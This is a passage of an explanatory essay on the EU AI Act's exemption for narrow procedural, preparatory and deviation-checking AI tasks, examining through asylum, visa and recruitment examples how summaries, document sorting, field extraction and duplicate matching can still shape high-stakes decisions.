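# Whether narrow procedural and preparatory AI tasks can materially influence high-stakes decisions

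## Minor AI tasks within high-stakes decisions

A high-stakes decision is one that seriously affects a person's rights, livelihood, health or liberty, such as a decision on asylum, a job, a welfare benefit or a court case. Some AI systems used in these decisions score the person or recommend an outcome. Others do smaller tasks, such as sorting files, transcribing an interview, translating a letter or pointing out a ruling that looks unusual. Some laws regulate these smaller tasks more lightly. The best known, the European Union's AI Act, exempts many of them from its heaviest duties on the ground that they do not materially influence the outcome. Whether that is true is largely an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from task to task.

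### One asylum application

A hypothetical applicant says he fled Syria and asks an EU country for protection. A caseworker will decide whether he may stay. Software can do small jobs at every stage of his case. Authorities already use some of the tools described here, and others come from examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in which the Commission explains how it interprets the EU's AI Act.

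At intake, an officer registers the asylum applicant. A tool can check his form and return it if a field is empty. His name must also be written in Latin letters, and since 2017 the German asylum office has had software that does this for Arabic names. According to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research, the software also indicates how common a spelling is in the applicant's claimed country of origin and in other countries. This clerical step therefore yields a small piece of evidence about where he comes from. Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025) reports that the EU's asylum agency promotes remote registration and automated translation as ways to save time and money.

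In the interview, which comes next, speech recognition can produce the transcript and a translation system can put it into the caseworker's language. Some member states already use automatic transcription, name transliteration and case matching, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in asylum procedures in the EU* (2025). Liontou, a caseworker in the Greek migration ministry, also lists self-registration, tele-interviewing and text mining in *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures* (2025).

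The office then builds a case file. A system can label each document as an identity paper, a medical record or an interview note, and mark exact duplicates. It can extract the location data from the man's phone, or set his latest statement beside an earlier one and highlight every word that differs.

The caseworker now has to judge whether she believes him and whether his account entitles him to protection. A language model can summarise the transcript for her, and a search assistant can find official information about conditions in Syria. Britain, which is outside the EU, uses both kinds of tool. Its interior ministry tested them in 2024. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, reports that the search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool to all caseworkers from April 2026.

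After she has decided and drafted her reasons, another tool can correct the grammar. Later, as a quality check, a system can review completed files and issue a deviation flag, a notice that a decision departs from the pattern of earlier ones.

No tool in this sequence scores the applicant or proposes an outcome. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) names twelve member states, including Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, as relatively advanced in testing or using AI to support asylum and migration decisions. It adds that some systems in this field do influence decisions and count as high-risk.

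### The AI Act in brief

"High-risk" is a legal class. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk, from banned practices to systems with minimal or no risk. High-risk AI systems are one level below the banned practices. Companies may sell them and authorities may use them, but under heavy duties. A system can enter the class through product safety law, for instance as a safety component of a machine, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. One of the listed uses is helping an authority examine asylum applications.

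The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. If an asylum office buys a summary tool from a software company, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

*Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Friedl and Gil Gasiola, 2024) describes the main duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Providers must identify and address foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, manage their data properly and keep logs of what the system does. Public bodies that deploy such a system, and some private companies, must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Act also requires human oversight. None of these duties apply to an exempt system, but its provider, who makes the first judgement on whether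 the exemption applies, must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database.

The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than EU legislators first planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), one reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards providers would use to comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published one standard by October 2026.

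The Commission's guidance is also late. The Act required it by 2 February 2026, but the draft only came out on 19 May. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. As of early December, the Commission appears not to have adopted it. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

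### The four exempted tasks

The third paragraph of *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online text, exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk class if the provider intends it for at least one of four kinds of task.

- A narrow procedural task is a limited, clearly defined operation, such as finding duplicates among a large number of applications.
- A system may improve the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a drafted document.
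- A system may detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as long as it does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. One example is software that checks whether a teacher has strayed from his or her usual grading.
- A preparatory task comes before the assessment of a case begins. Translating the initial documents is one.

The exemption does not cover systems that perform profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as reliability or behaviour. These systems always stay in the high-risk class.

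The legislators gave their reasons in *Recital 53*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. They define a system without material influence as one that lacks "an impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making", whether a human or a machine decides. Their reasons for expecting little influence differ among the four tasks. They regard procedural tasks as too narrow to carry more than limited risks, and they see language polishing as an extra layer on human work. Deviation checks come after a person has finished assessing the case, while preparatory tasks come before the assessment, which in the legislators' view makes the possible impact of preparation very low.

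These arguments all rest on the inference that a task's effect is small given its type or its place in the decision process, and that inference is open to doubt.

### How a minor task could change an outcome

Friedl and Gil Gasiola argued as soon as the text was settled that even procedural or preparatory automation might greatly influence outcomes because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different judgement. Such automation can also influence outcomes by three other routes, which do not depend on a caseworker trusting the machine too much.

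Minor AI tasks most directly influence a decision by changing what information reaches the decision-maker. She knows the applicant's history through a transcript, a translation, a file and perhaps a summary. Suppose he mentions once, on page 31, that the police detained his brother, and the summary omits this. If she uses the summary to choose which pages to reread, she may never consider the detention, however carefully she weighs the facts in front of her.

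Such omissions do occur. In the British pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that after the general release, 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or about 22%. The Home Office has not published the form its checkers used, so the two rates may reflect different standards. According to Open Rights Group, experts checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July 2026. A failed summary does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision, because the caseworker still has the transcript. Applicants may correct the record of their interview, but by Illingworth's account they never see the summary, so they cannot help the caseworker catch errors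 in it.

A tool can also influence a decision through the way it presents accurate material. Two interpreters will rarely choose the same words, so many of the highlighted differences between the man's two statements will mean nothing. They may still look like a list of contradictions, while the passages in which he told the same story twice stay unmarked. The European Commission would exempt this tool as long as it highlights only verbatim differences and does not label any of them as a credibility concern. That is a sensible limit on the tool's output, but it does not address how the highlighting affects the reader.

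The last way a minor AI task can influence outcomes is by selecting which cases and decisions get a second look. In a hypothetical example, an office makes 500 grants and 500 refusals, and its reviewers reverse one in ten of the decisions they re-examine, whichever way the decision went. If the system flags 100 grants and 20 refusals, the reviewers will turn ten grants into refusals and two refusals into grants. Eight fewer people receive protection, although no reviewer was biased and the system evaluated nobody's claim. The European Commission accepts some influence of this kind, since in its reading the comparison may inform a human review that changes or replaces the original assessment.

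### The case for leaving minor tasks alone

Most office software is used in some important decision. Asylum offices use programs to scan letters, book interpreters, search archives and check spelling, and a growing number of these contain AI. Without an exemption, many would be classed as high-risk. The European Commission treats a tool that corrects grammar in a finished asylum decision as an Annex III system that escapes the high-risk class only through the exemption. Otherwise, its provider would need risk management, logs and human oversight, even though the tool does little more than a spell-checker.

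Classifying minor AI tools as high-risk costs money. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. The figure is second-hand and may not fit small tools, but an authority that built ten of them itself would pay the cost for each one. The classification would also take up regulators' time. Friedl and Gil Gasiola worry that enforcement authorities will lack the resources to investigate systems that claim the exemption. The same shortage would be a reason not to enlarge the high-risk class, since inspectors who must check duplicate detectors have less time for software that scores people.

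Data protection rules and the guarantees of asylum procedure still apply to exempt tools. The Commission acknowledges that certain risks may remain with these systems. It defends the exemption as proportionate, arguing that the high-risk class should include only uses with a significant risk and that the rules should not burden the majority of systems that happen to operate in a sensitive area.

Defenders of the exemption can also point out that without AI, the same tasks fall to people with heavy workloads. Interview transcripts in Britain can exceed fifty pages. An officer who skims one also leaves things out, and nobody proposes to classify her notes as high-risk. In the Home Office pilots, caseworkers with the summary tool got through a transcript 23 minutes faster than colleagues without it, a saving of 32%, and the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Quality reviewers approved about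 the same share of decisions with and without the tools. None of the caseworkers interviewed about the summaries felt that they had influenced their decisions.

This is evidence for the exemption's premise, but it is thin. The summary pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. If about half of claims succeed, the grant rates of two groups this size could differ by about 11 percentage points by chance alone, so a sizeable effect could have gone unnoticed. The ministry notes that the numbers were too small to test for differences across all groups of applicants. Specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so the pilot could not show how a faulty summary affects a decision. The 23 minutes saved came out of the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, which is when they would have to notice an omission.

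The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A duplicate detector that works rarely needs the full set of duties, but the case for them is stronger with a summary tool that drops facts from one transcript in ten. The two sides disagree mostly about how much each kind of task influences decisions, and who should have to show it.

### Contributing and making a difference

People disagree partly because "influence" can mean two things. A task may contribute to a decision, meaning that the decision-maker needs its result to decide, or it may make a difference, meaning that she would have decided differently without the AI output.

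Transcription contributes to nearly every asylum decision, because the caseworker cannot assess an interview without a record of it. But if a human typist's transcript would have led her to the same decision, the AI system did not change the outcome. The caseworker could do without the search assistant and read the country reports herself, but if it finds a report of arrests in the applicant's home town that she would have missed, she may grant a claim she would otherwise have refused. That would be material influence, because the definition in Recital 53 covers changes for the better as well as for the worse.

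A transcription system's influence is best judged against the way the office would otherwise have done the work. Compared with having no transcript at all, every such system would be decisive, and the exemption would cover almost nothing. Compared with the office's alternative, the system's effect depends on the errors each method makes and on how close the case is. If a transcript gives the year of an arrest as 2016 instead of 2019, the error hardly matters when conditions in Syria alone settle the asylum claim, but it can lead to refusal when the applicant's credibility rests on consistent dates.

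A system that does the same narrow task each time may leave ninety-nine outcomes unchanged and change the hundredth. Recital 53 does not specify how many outcomes a system must change for its influence to be material.

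## How the EU AI Act decides that a task is minor

Under the AI Act, a provider classifies its system before selling it or putting it into service. The Act does not require anyone to count the outcomes that the system changes. A system whose purpose falls under one of the uses in Annex III is high-risk unless it does not profile people, its task meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), and it is not part of a larger system that influences the decision. Lawyers disagree about whether meeting a condition is enough, or whether the system must also have no material influence on the outcome.

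### Purpose instead of measured effect

Classification starts from the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats high-risk tasks as intended if a company markets a language model as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude them. Banning such tasks in the terms of service is not enough if the company's own examples show recruiters using the model to rank candidates.

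An organisation can also become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. An employer that does this with an off-the-shelf model takes on the provider's duties.

Judging a system by its purpose is practical because the provider must classify it before it reaches the market, when there are no decisions to examine. The European Commission also notes that a classification has the same effect in every member state, which would be hard to achieve if it depended on measured influence. A translation tool, for example, may have almost no effect on decisions in an office where interpreters check its output, but a considerable effect in an office without interpreters. A test based on results would put the same tool in two legal classes, and its class might change when an office lost staff.

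The drawback is that a provider can state a tool's purpose correctly and still misjudge its effect. The Act separates the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside it. Suppose the instructions for a summary tool tell caseworkers to read the full transcript as well, but a caseworker with forty files reads only the summary. The summary then strongly influences her decision. But that influence arguably comes from a use the provider did not intend, and if so, it would not count towards the classification.

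A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by requiring a person to approve every output. The European Commission argues that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider that arranges it must still meet the other requirements. Human involvement matters only as evidence about the task. For example, a tool that corrects a text counts as improving completed human work only if a person has already completed the text.

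### The bar on profiling

The bar on profiling applies no matter how small the system's task is. Because AI systems always process data automatically, the European Commission tells providers to check whether the system uses personal data and whether it is meant to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, economic situation or health.

Evaluation involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. Sorting applicants by age is not necessarily profiling, but using their age to predict how long they will stay in a job would be. A customs system that rates shipments by route and container number does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

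The bar protects officials and recruiters as well as applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews. That system is high-risk even though detecting deviations is one of the exempted tasks.

This example is in tension with the exemption for software that checks a teacher's grading. Checking grades for consistency comes close to evaluating the teacher's performance at work, because the grades reveal something about the teacher. The Commission would presumably answer that the software evaluates a set of decisions rather than the person who made them. That distinction is easy to maintain when the report covers a whole school, but much harder when it covers one named teacher.

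### Where each condition stops

The provider has to show that its system meets one of the four conditions. The European Commission wants each condition read narrowly because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. The list is also closed, and Data Protection Report observes that the draft appears to leave no general exemption for systems without significant risk. Even excellent evidence that a tool never changes a decision would not exempt it if its task is not on the list.

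A narrow procedural task may take place at any point, even in the middle of the assessment. The European Commission means software that categorises data or changes its format, structure or presentation. Software that makes value judgements, for example by labelling material as useful or less useful, scoring it or ranking it, is likely to have a broader effect on the assessment and does not qualify. Data Protection Report gives a recruitment example of how fine the distinction can be. A system performs a narrow procedural task if it writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already listed, but not if it works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the job.

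A system improves completed human work only if a person has finished an activity that produced a result and the system makes that result better. The European Commission treats the legislators' choice of "improve" over "review" as significant. The system may make changes, but its purpose must not be to deliver a materially different result, and the changes should not affect the rights or the legal or economic position of the people concerned. Software that checks an official's decision and offers a substantially different solution therefore does not meet the condition.

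Yet the Commission also accepts systems that flag errors or contradictions in finished work. An official who learns that her reasons contradict each other may well reverse her decision, so an exempt tool can prompt a change in somebody's legal position. The Commission's two statements are consistent only if the exemption depends on who produces the new result. On that reading, the software may point out a problem if it leaves the solution to the official.

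The Commission allows a more substantive role to systems that detect decision-making patterns or departures from them, within three limits:

- The official must have completed the assessment, including every necessary step.
- The system may compare the decision with earlier ones, but it may not derive criteria from the earlier decisions and propose a new assessment based on them.
- The comparison may replace or influence the original assessment only through proper human review. The reviewer has to look again at what the official took into account, together with the system's result.

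A system that flags a decision as unusual must also give the reviewer information about the discrepancy. Without it, the reviewer cannot tell whether the case was unusual too, and so cannot review the decision properly.

The European Commission judges whether a preparatory task is minor by its role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision. The output may give general or supplementary information to the official, but it must not recommend an outcome or evaluate the specific case. For example, a benefits office could use a system that points its staff to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines.

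Both parts of this test are less clear than they look. A task's distance from the final decision is a weak guide to its influence, because a fact left out at the start is missing at every later stage. To find the relevant provisions, a system also has to take some account of the case. Suppose it lists the rule that people with savings receive less, but leaves out an exception for money received as compensation for an injury. Although the system has supplied only general legal information, an official who trusts the list may refuse a claim she should have granted.

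The conditions also overlap, and a provider needs to meet only one. The legislators name searching as a preparatory task, and nearly every search tool ranks its results. Ranking would weaken the claim that a search is a narrow procedural task, but the provider can instead claim that it is preparatory, as long as the search precedes the assessment and the ranking does not amount to an evaluation of the case.

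A system that meets a condition on its own can still lose the exemption when combined with other systems. The European Commission treats several systems as one high-risk system if they jointly have a material influence on an individual decision. Material influence is an explicit test for such combinations, but it is much less certain whether the test also applies to a single system.

### Does meeting a condition settle the matter?

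Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This rule applies if any one of four listed conditions is met.

Both sides of the dispute can cite paragraph 88 of the European Commission's draft guidelines. The Commission states there that there is no separate assessment of risk besides the conditions. It then adds that the conditions must be read in light of the opening sentence, under which the system should not materially influence the outcome.

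This can be read to mean that meeting a condition is enough to qualify for the exemption. Under this conditions reading, the legislators judged in advance that four kinds of task carry little risk, and a provider only has to show that its system performs one of them. Data Protection Report reads the draft this way. Under the influence reading, a system must meet a condition and also have no material influence. The law firm Gowling WLG comes closer to this reading when it describes the exemption as covering Annex III systems that "do not materially impact decisions or risk outcomes" and calls it fact-specific.

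The difference matters when a task looks minor but isn't. For example, the legislators regard translating the first documents in an asylum case as preparatory. Suppose tests show that a translation system regularly gets dates wrong in one language, and that applicants who speak that language lose cases they would otherwise have won. The system is still exempt under the conditions reading but high-risk under the influence reading.

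The wording of the article favours the conditions reading. The rule applies where "any" condition is met, which would be untrue if a provider also had to show the absence of influence. Other parts of Article 6 also support this reading. The Commission may add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that further Annex III systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Evidence about influence is therefore a reason to change the list of conditions. If studies showed that preparatory tools often alter decisions, the Commission would have to delete or narrow the condition for all of them.

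The European Commission's instructions for providers also fit this reading. A provider that uses the exemption must record the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why, and why it does no profiling. The list has no separate item on influence, though one would be expected if the absence of influence were a separate requirement.

Deviation checks are especially hard to reconcile with the influence reading, which requires every exempt system to be free of material influence. Article 6(3) only forbids these checks to "replace or influence the previously completed human assessment, without proper human review", so they may influence it with proper review. Under the influence reading, a check would lose its exemption if it led reviewers to correct wrong decisions, even though that is its purpose.

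The influence reading also requires more than the opening sentence does. The words "including by" make the absence of material influence one way for a system to pose no significant risk, and there may be others. For example, a tool might change some outcomes without threatening anyone's health, safety or rights.

Still, there are arguments for the influence reading. Under the conditions reading, the opening sentence serves little purpose except to explain the list, and courts usually try to give every part of a law a function. Recital 53 also defines a system without material influence, which would be odd if nobody ever had to apply the definition. According to the recital, such a system "could include situations" in which a condition is met. This wording is looser than the article's and suggests that meeting a condition is a sign of low influence, not proof of it. The Commission likewise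 writes that systems meeting a condition "typically" have no material influence, which leaves room for exceptions.

However, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and parts of Recital 53 support the opposite reading. In the recital, the legislators assume that preparatory tasks have a low impact because they are preparatory. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission instead writes that the preparatory nature of the task "should be such that" its possible impact is very low, which is closer to a requirement.

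The two statements in paragraph 88 are compatible if influence helps determine what the conditions mean. A task that obviously affects the substance of decisions is then not "narrow" or "preparatory", and there is no second test after the conditions. The Commission probably intends this reading. It explains why scores disqualify a sorting tool, and why the Commission defends the legal reference system partly on the ground that its output does not materially influence the decision.

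This solution works less well when the meaning of a condition is clear. Translating the initial documents comes before the assessment even if the system translates them badly, and making "preparatory" depend on an error rate would strain the word's meaning. On the text of the article, then, the conditions reading is stronger, with influence as a guide in doubtful cases. The EU's Court of Justice may still decide otherwise, since it tends to interpret exceptions strictly and to give weight to a law's purpose.

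### How the exemption entered the Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such exemption. A system was high-risk if its purpose was listed in Annex III. The Parliament and the Council both then wanted to exempt some of these systems, but they chose different tests.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed in 2022 to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory in respect of the relevant action or decision to be taken". Under the European Parliament's 2023 version, a system on the list would be high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk". A provider that saw no such risk would have to notify a national authority, which would then have three months to respond. Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), a statement by 118 organisations, quotes and rejects both tests.

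The signatories objected mainly that the company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. They predicted that this would create legal uncertainty, that countries would interpret the law differently, and that authorities would lack the resources to check providers' assessments. They also expected unscrupulous developers to gain an advantage over responsible ones, and asked the legislators to restore the original text.

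The negotiators kept an exemption and combined the two approaches. A Council of the EU (2023) paper, written before talks on 2 and 3 October 2023, describes a compromise in which Annex III systems would be high-risk by default, unless they exceptionally posed no significant risk of harm.

Later that month the Parliament's legal office criticised the exemptions, which the negotiators called filters. Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reports that the leading members of the Parliament largely kept the filters but revised them, with criteria that included minimal influence on the outcome of a decision. The legal office's criticism had less formal standing than press coverage suggested. Schmalenberger (2023) describes in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’* asking the Parliament for the opinion and being told that its Legal Service had not issued one. There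 was only an informal paper of 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, which the Parliament then published.

Another Council of the EU (2023) paper put forward the classification of high-risk systems for provisional agreement on 24 October. Two days later, Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported that the institutions had agreed on the wording of Article 6.

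This history helps explain why the article is hard to read. The Parliament's test concerned harm, and the Council's concerned the role of the system's output in the decision. The final text includes a phrase for each test and then a list of tasks, and it is not entirely clear how the three relate. The default classification of Annex III systems as high-risk supports a narrow reading of the conditions, but it does not show whether a system that meets one condition must also pass a further test.

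The Council's "purely accessory" wording might have been stricter than the final text for tools that a decision depends on. An interview transcript is hardly "purely accessory" to an asylum decision based on that interview, even when the transcript makes no difference to the result. The final wording is more lenient toward such a tool because it refers to influence on the outcome. The final article also omits the Parliament's three-month period for the authority to respond, so the provider does not have to wait for anyone to agree.

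Friedl and Gil Gasiola (Verfassungsblog, 2024) found the result somewhat disappointing because the exceptions could let dangerous systems escape regulation.

### Reactions to the 2026 draft

The Commission opened a consultation on the draft guidelines the day it published them. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor of compliance software, the Commission later extended the deadline from 23 June to 23 July. The draft is not law, but the company advises providers to take it seriously because market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, will start from the Commission's interpretation. A provider that departs from that interpretation therefore needs to document good reasons.

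The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) suggests that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate, and notes that it brings obligations of its own. The draft supports both points. Neither human approval of every output nor a general argument that a tool is harmless is enough to qualify for the exemption.

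The draft does less to answer the objection that civil-society groups raised in 2023. The Commission has narrowed the conditions, which leaves the provider less discretion, but the provider still makes the first judgement. The 118 organisations had asked for a process that was "objective, coherent and legally certain", and for the Act to put the rights of affected people first. These two demands conflict here. The conditions reading is more certain, because an authority can compare the provider's description of a task with a list, but it would leave the faulty translation system in the example above exempt. The influence reading would not exempt that system, but it would require the provider to judge, before anyone has used its product, how much the product will change other people's decisions.

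## Structuring, sorting and matching records

Before a caseworker opens a file, software may already have copied its contents into database fields, sorted its documents into folders and compared it with other files. The legislators' examples of narrow procedural tasks are of this kind: turning unstructured data into structured data, classifying incoming documents and detecting duplicates. These tasks do not require an opinion about the case, but errors in them can change what the caseworker sees or whether the case reaches her at all.

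| Task | Input | Output | Possible error | Effect before anyone assesses the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields | A scanned form or CV | Names, dates, job titles | The tool skips a job | A fact is missing |
| Assigning categories | A document | A folder | A medical report goes into the travel folder | The file seems to lack evidence |
| Checking completeness | A form | "Complete" or "incomplete" | The tool overlooks an attached page | The office returns a valid form, and the applicant may miss a deadline |
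| Verifying credentials | A licence number and a register | "Confirmed" or "not confirmed" | The register has a former surname | A qualified person looks unqualified |
| Detecting duplicates | Two or more records | Same person or different people | Two people share a name and birth date | One person acquires another's history |

### Extracting facts from documents

To extract a field, a system has to recognise the characters on the page and work out which field they belong to. Language models that can process images make mistakes at both steps. In *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a test of such models, one model read a tax amount of 2.32 as 4.32, and a net total was given as a gross amount. Models also supplied values that were not in the document, particularly when the requested field was missing. An invented value is arguably worse than a blank, because a reader can at least see that a blank needs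 checking.

Poor originals make this worse. In *CC-OCR V2* (2026), crumpled and blurred pages led to substantial omissions and substitutions, and with some less common scripts the models switched to unrelated English text. An asylum applicant's papers are more likely than a printed tax form to have these problems. Sorting errors can also cause extraction errors. *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a system that identifies a document's type and then chooses extraction instructions for that type, so a wrong type can produce a whole set of wrong values.

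Accuracy also varies a lot between fields. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares models on 750 cheque-like documents, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) with recall (the share of true values that the tool finds). GPT-4.1 scored a perfect 1.0 for the name of the bank and 0.96 for the amount, but only 0.79 for the date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 99% of the true dates but returned 686 wrong dates along with 304 right ones. Many decisions depend on a date, such as when a claim arrived or when a job ended.

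Yet dates are easy to extract from other documents. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested systems on 100 real CVs from Alibaba's personnel system, and the language model Claude-4 scored 0.99 for dates. A provider's accuracy figure for one type of document is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on another.

CVs are difficult to parse because about one in five has several columns or another layout that breaks the normal reading order. A commercial parser correctly extracted 75% of the fields in the real CVs, and Claude-4 extracted 90%. A small model trained for the task reached 96% when software first restored the reading order. Long job descriptions were the hardest to extract. Claude-4 scored 0.55 on them without the layout software and 0.85 with it.

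Zhu and colleagues also added two safeguards against invented text. For long descriptions, the model returns line numbers and the software copies those lines from the CV. The software then discards any entry whose key details, such as employer and job title, do not appear in the original. These safeguards work well against invented text, but they cannot restore a job the model overlooked.

Newer models still make basic mistakes. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes 260 errors that GPT-5.4-mini made on scanned cognitive tests. Misread numbers accounted for 90 and ambiguous drawings for 81. Upside-down scans also systematically lowered performance. An office could prevent this by checking each page's orientation.

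### Visa files, forms, accreditations and CVs

The European Commission would exempt a system that scans visa files, converts them into text for indexing, puts each item into a fixed folder such as "travel itinerary" or "supporting evidence", and marks exact duplicates. Suppose the system puts a letter from the applicant's employer, which shows that she has a job to return to, into the travel folder. An officer who reads the whole file will find the letter, but one who opens only "supporting evidence" may refuse the visa for lack of such proof.

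The Commission's condition that the system must not hide or filter out documents helps because the letter stays in the file, but it does not ensure that anyone opens the right folder. The office could also send the applicant a list of the documents it has on record under each heading, since she knows what she submitted.

The Commission would also exempt a tool that flags incomplete forms so that the office can return them. Missing an incomplete form does little harm, because the caseworker will probably notice the gap. Flagging a complete form is more serious, because the applicant may miss the deadline after the office returns it. If an office receives 10,000 forms a year, the tool wrongly flags 1% of them, and one in ten of those applicants then misses the deadline, ten people a year lose their claims without anyone having assessed them.

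A clerk who checks each flagged form before it is returned would catch most of these errors. A rule that returned forms keep their original filing date would make most of the remaining errors harmless, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the tool.

Two more examples come from the European Commission's *Employment* page. One is a tool that checks professional accreditations, for example by looking up a lawyer's bar number in the bar association's register. It returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up problems by hand. A lawyer who has changed her surname may come back as "not confirmed". A phone call would clear this up, but only if someone makes it before the employer draws up the shortlist.

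Manual follow-up does not catch the opposite error, a false match. If a mistyped number belongs to another lawyer with the same name, the tool returns "confirmed" and nobody has a reason to look again. The employer can catch this by asking for the original certificate before hiring.

The European Commission treats background checks that sort applicants into risk categories as high-risk, and notes that employers may exclude "high risk" applicants before anyone reads their files. A recruiter with 300 applications could exclude applicants marked "not confirmed" in the same way. The accreditation check is still a much better candidate for exemption, because it checks one fact and the applicant can easily disprove a wrong result.

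The other example is a system that organises the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search. The Commission considers that this has no material impact on selection, and calls it a narrow procedural task, though it cites the provision on preparatory tasks. This is the least convincing of the four examples, because a recruiter who searches for "payroll" and gets forty names will not know that the system left out a forty-first applicant whose payroll experience it failed to extract.

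*JobMatchAI* (2026), which describes a job-matching platform, shows how much an AI tool can miss when it extracts skills from CVs. On 45 CVs, 94% of the skills the extractor listed were correct, but it found only 12% of the skills it should have found. A database built this way would look accurate to a recruiter, because nearly every skill she saw would be correct. The developers identified the missed skills as the main limit on finding suitable candidates later.

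This is an extreme result from a small test, and the extractor did not use a large language model. The best system that Zhu and colleagues tested would probably lose far fewer people. But Zhao and Wei (2026) warn in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that correctly formatted extraction does not show that a search will return everyone it should.

The Commission classifies a very similar tool as high-risk. The tool searches an agency's CV databases and other sources using the recruiter's criteria, and produces a shortlist. The legal difference is that this tool selects candidates, whereas the recruiter selects them herself when she uses the exempt database. The result may be the same for an applicant whose key skill is missing from the database.

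An employer could reduce the risk by searching the full text of the CVs as well as the extracted fields, or by letting applicants correct their profiles. It would also help if an empty field clearly meant "not found" instead of "no".

### Why most duplicate matches can be wrong

Suppose an authority holds 1,000,000 benefit records, of which 1,000 are duplicates. Its matching tool flags 99% of the duplicates (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other records (its false-match rate).

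- Correct matches: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- False matches: 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995
- Share of matches that are wrong: 4,995 ÷ (990 + 4,995) ≈ 83%

The provider could truthfully advertise that the tool classifies 99.5% of records correctly, even though five out of six flagged records are not duplicates. Most flags are wrong because duplicates are rare. If the same million records contained 100,000 duplicates, the tool would flag 99,000 records correctly and 4,500 wrongly, so about 4% of its flags would be wrong. A test on data with many duplicates can therefore make a tool look much more reliable than it will be in use.

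A false-match rate of 0.5% is also harder to achieve than it sounds. A million records form about 500 billion possible pairs, so 4,995 false matches are about one error per 100 million pairs.

The harm from the false matches depends on what the authority does with them. If a clerk spends five minutes on each of the 5,985 flagged records, the work takes about 500 hours and most claimants never notice. If the authority suspends payments first and investigates afterwards, nearly 5,000 people lose money because of a task that the legislators consider procedural.

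### Exact and probabilistic matching

Exact matching matches two records only if certain fields are identical, so it misses people whose details vary between records. Amnesty International (2024) gives the example of "N Radha Murali Krishna", whose name might appear elsewhere as "N Radha Muralee Krishna".

Probabilistic matching instead estimates how likely it is that two records belong to the same person. The software cleans the data, discards pairs that clearly do not match and scores the similarity of the rest. Pairs that score above a threshold count as matches. This catches spelling variants but can also join the records of different people with similar details. Lowering the threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones, so whoever sets it determines who bears the errors. Amnesty International argues that a government buying such a system to save money on fraud has an incentive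 to accept more false matches.

Exact matching produces false matches too, because two people can have identical details. Among 100 people with the same first name, surname and year of birth, there are 4,950 pairs, and about 14 of those pairs will share a birthday by chance if birthdays are spread evenly over the year. Comparing files doesn't carry this risk, because two attachments with exactly the same characters are duplicates, so the Commission's visa example is fairly safe on this point. The legislators' phrase "detect duplicates" covers comparisons of both people and files.

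### Crosscheck

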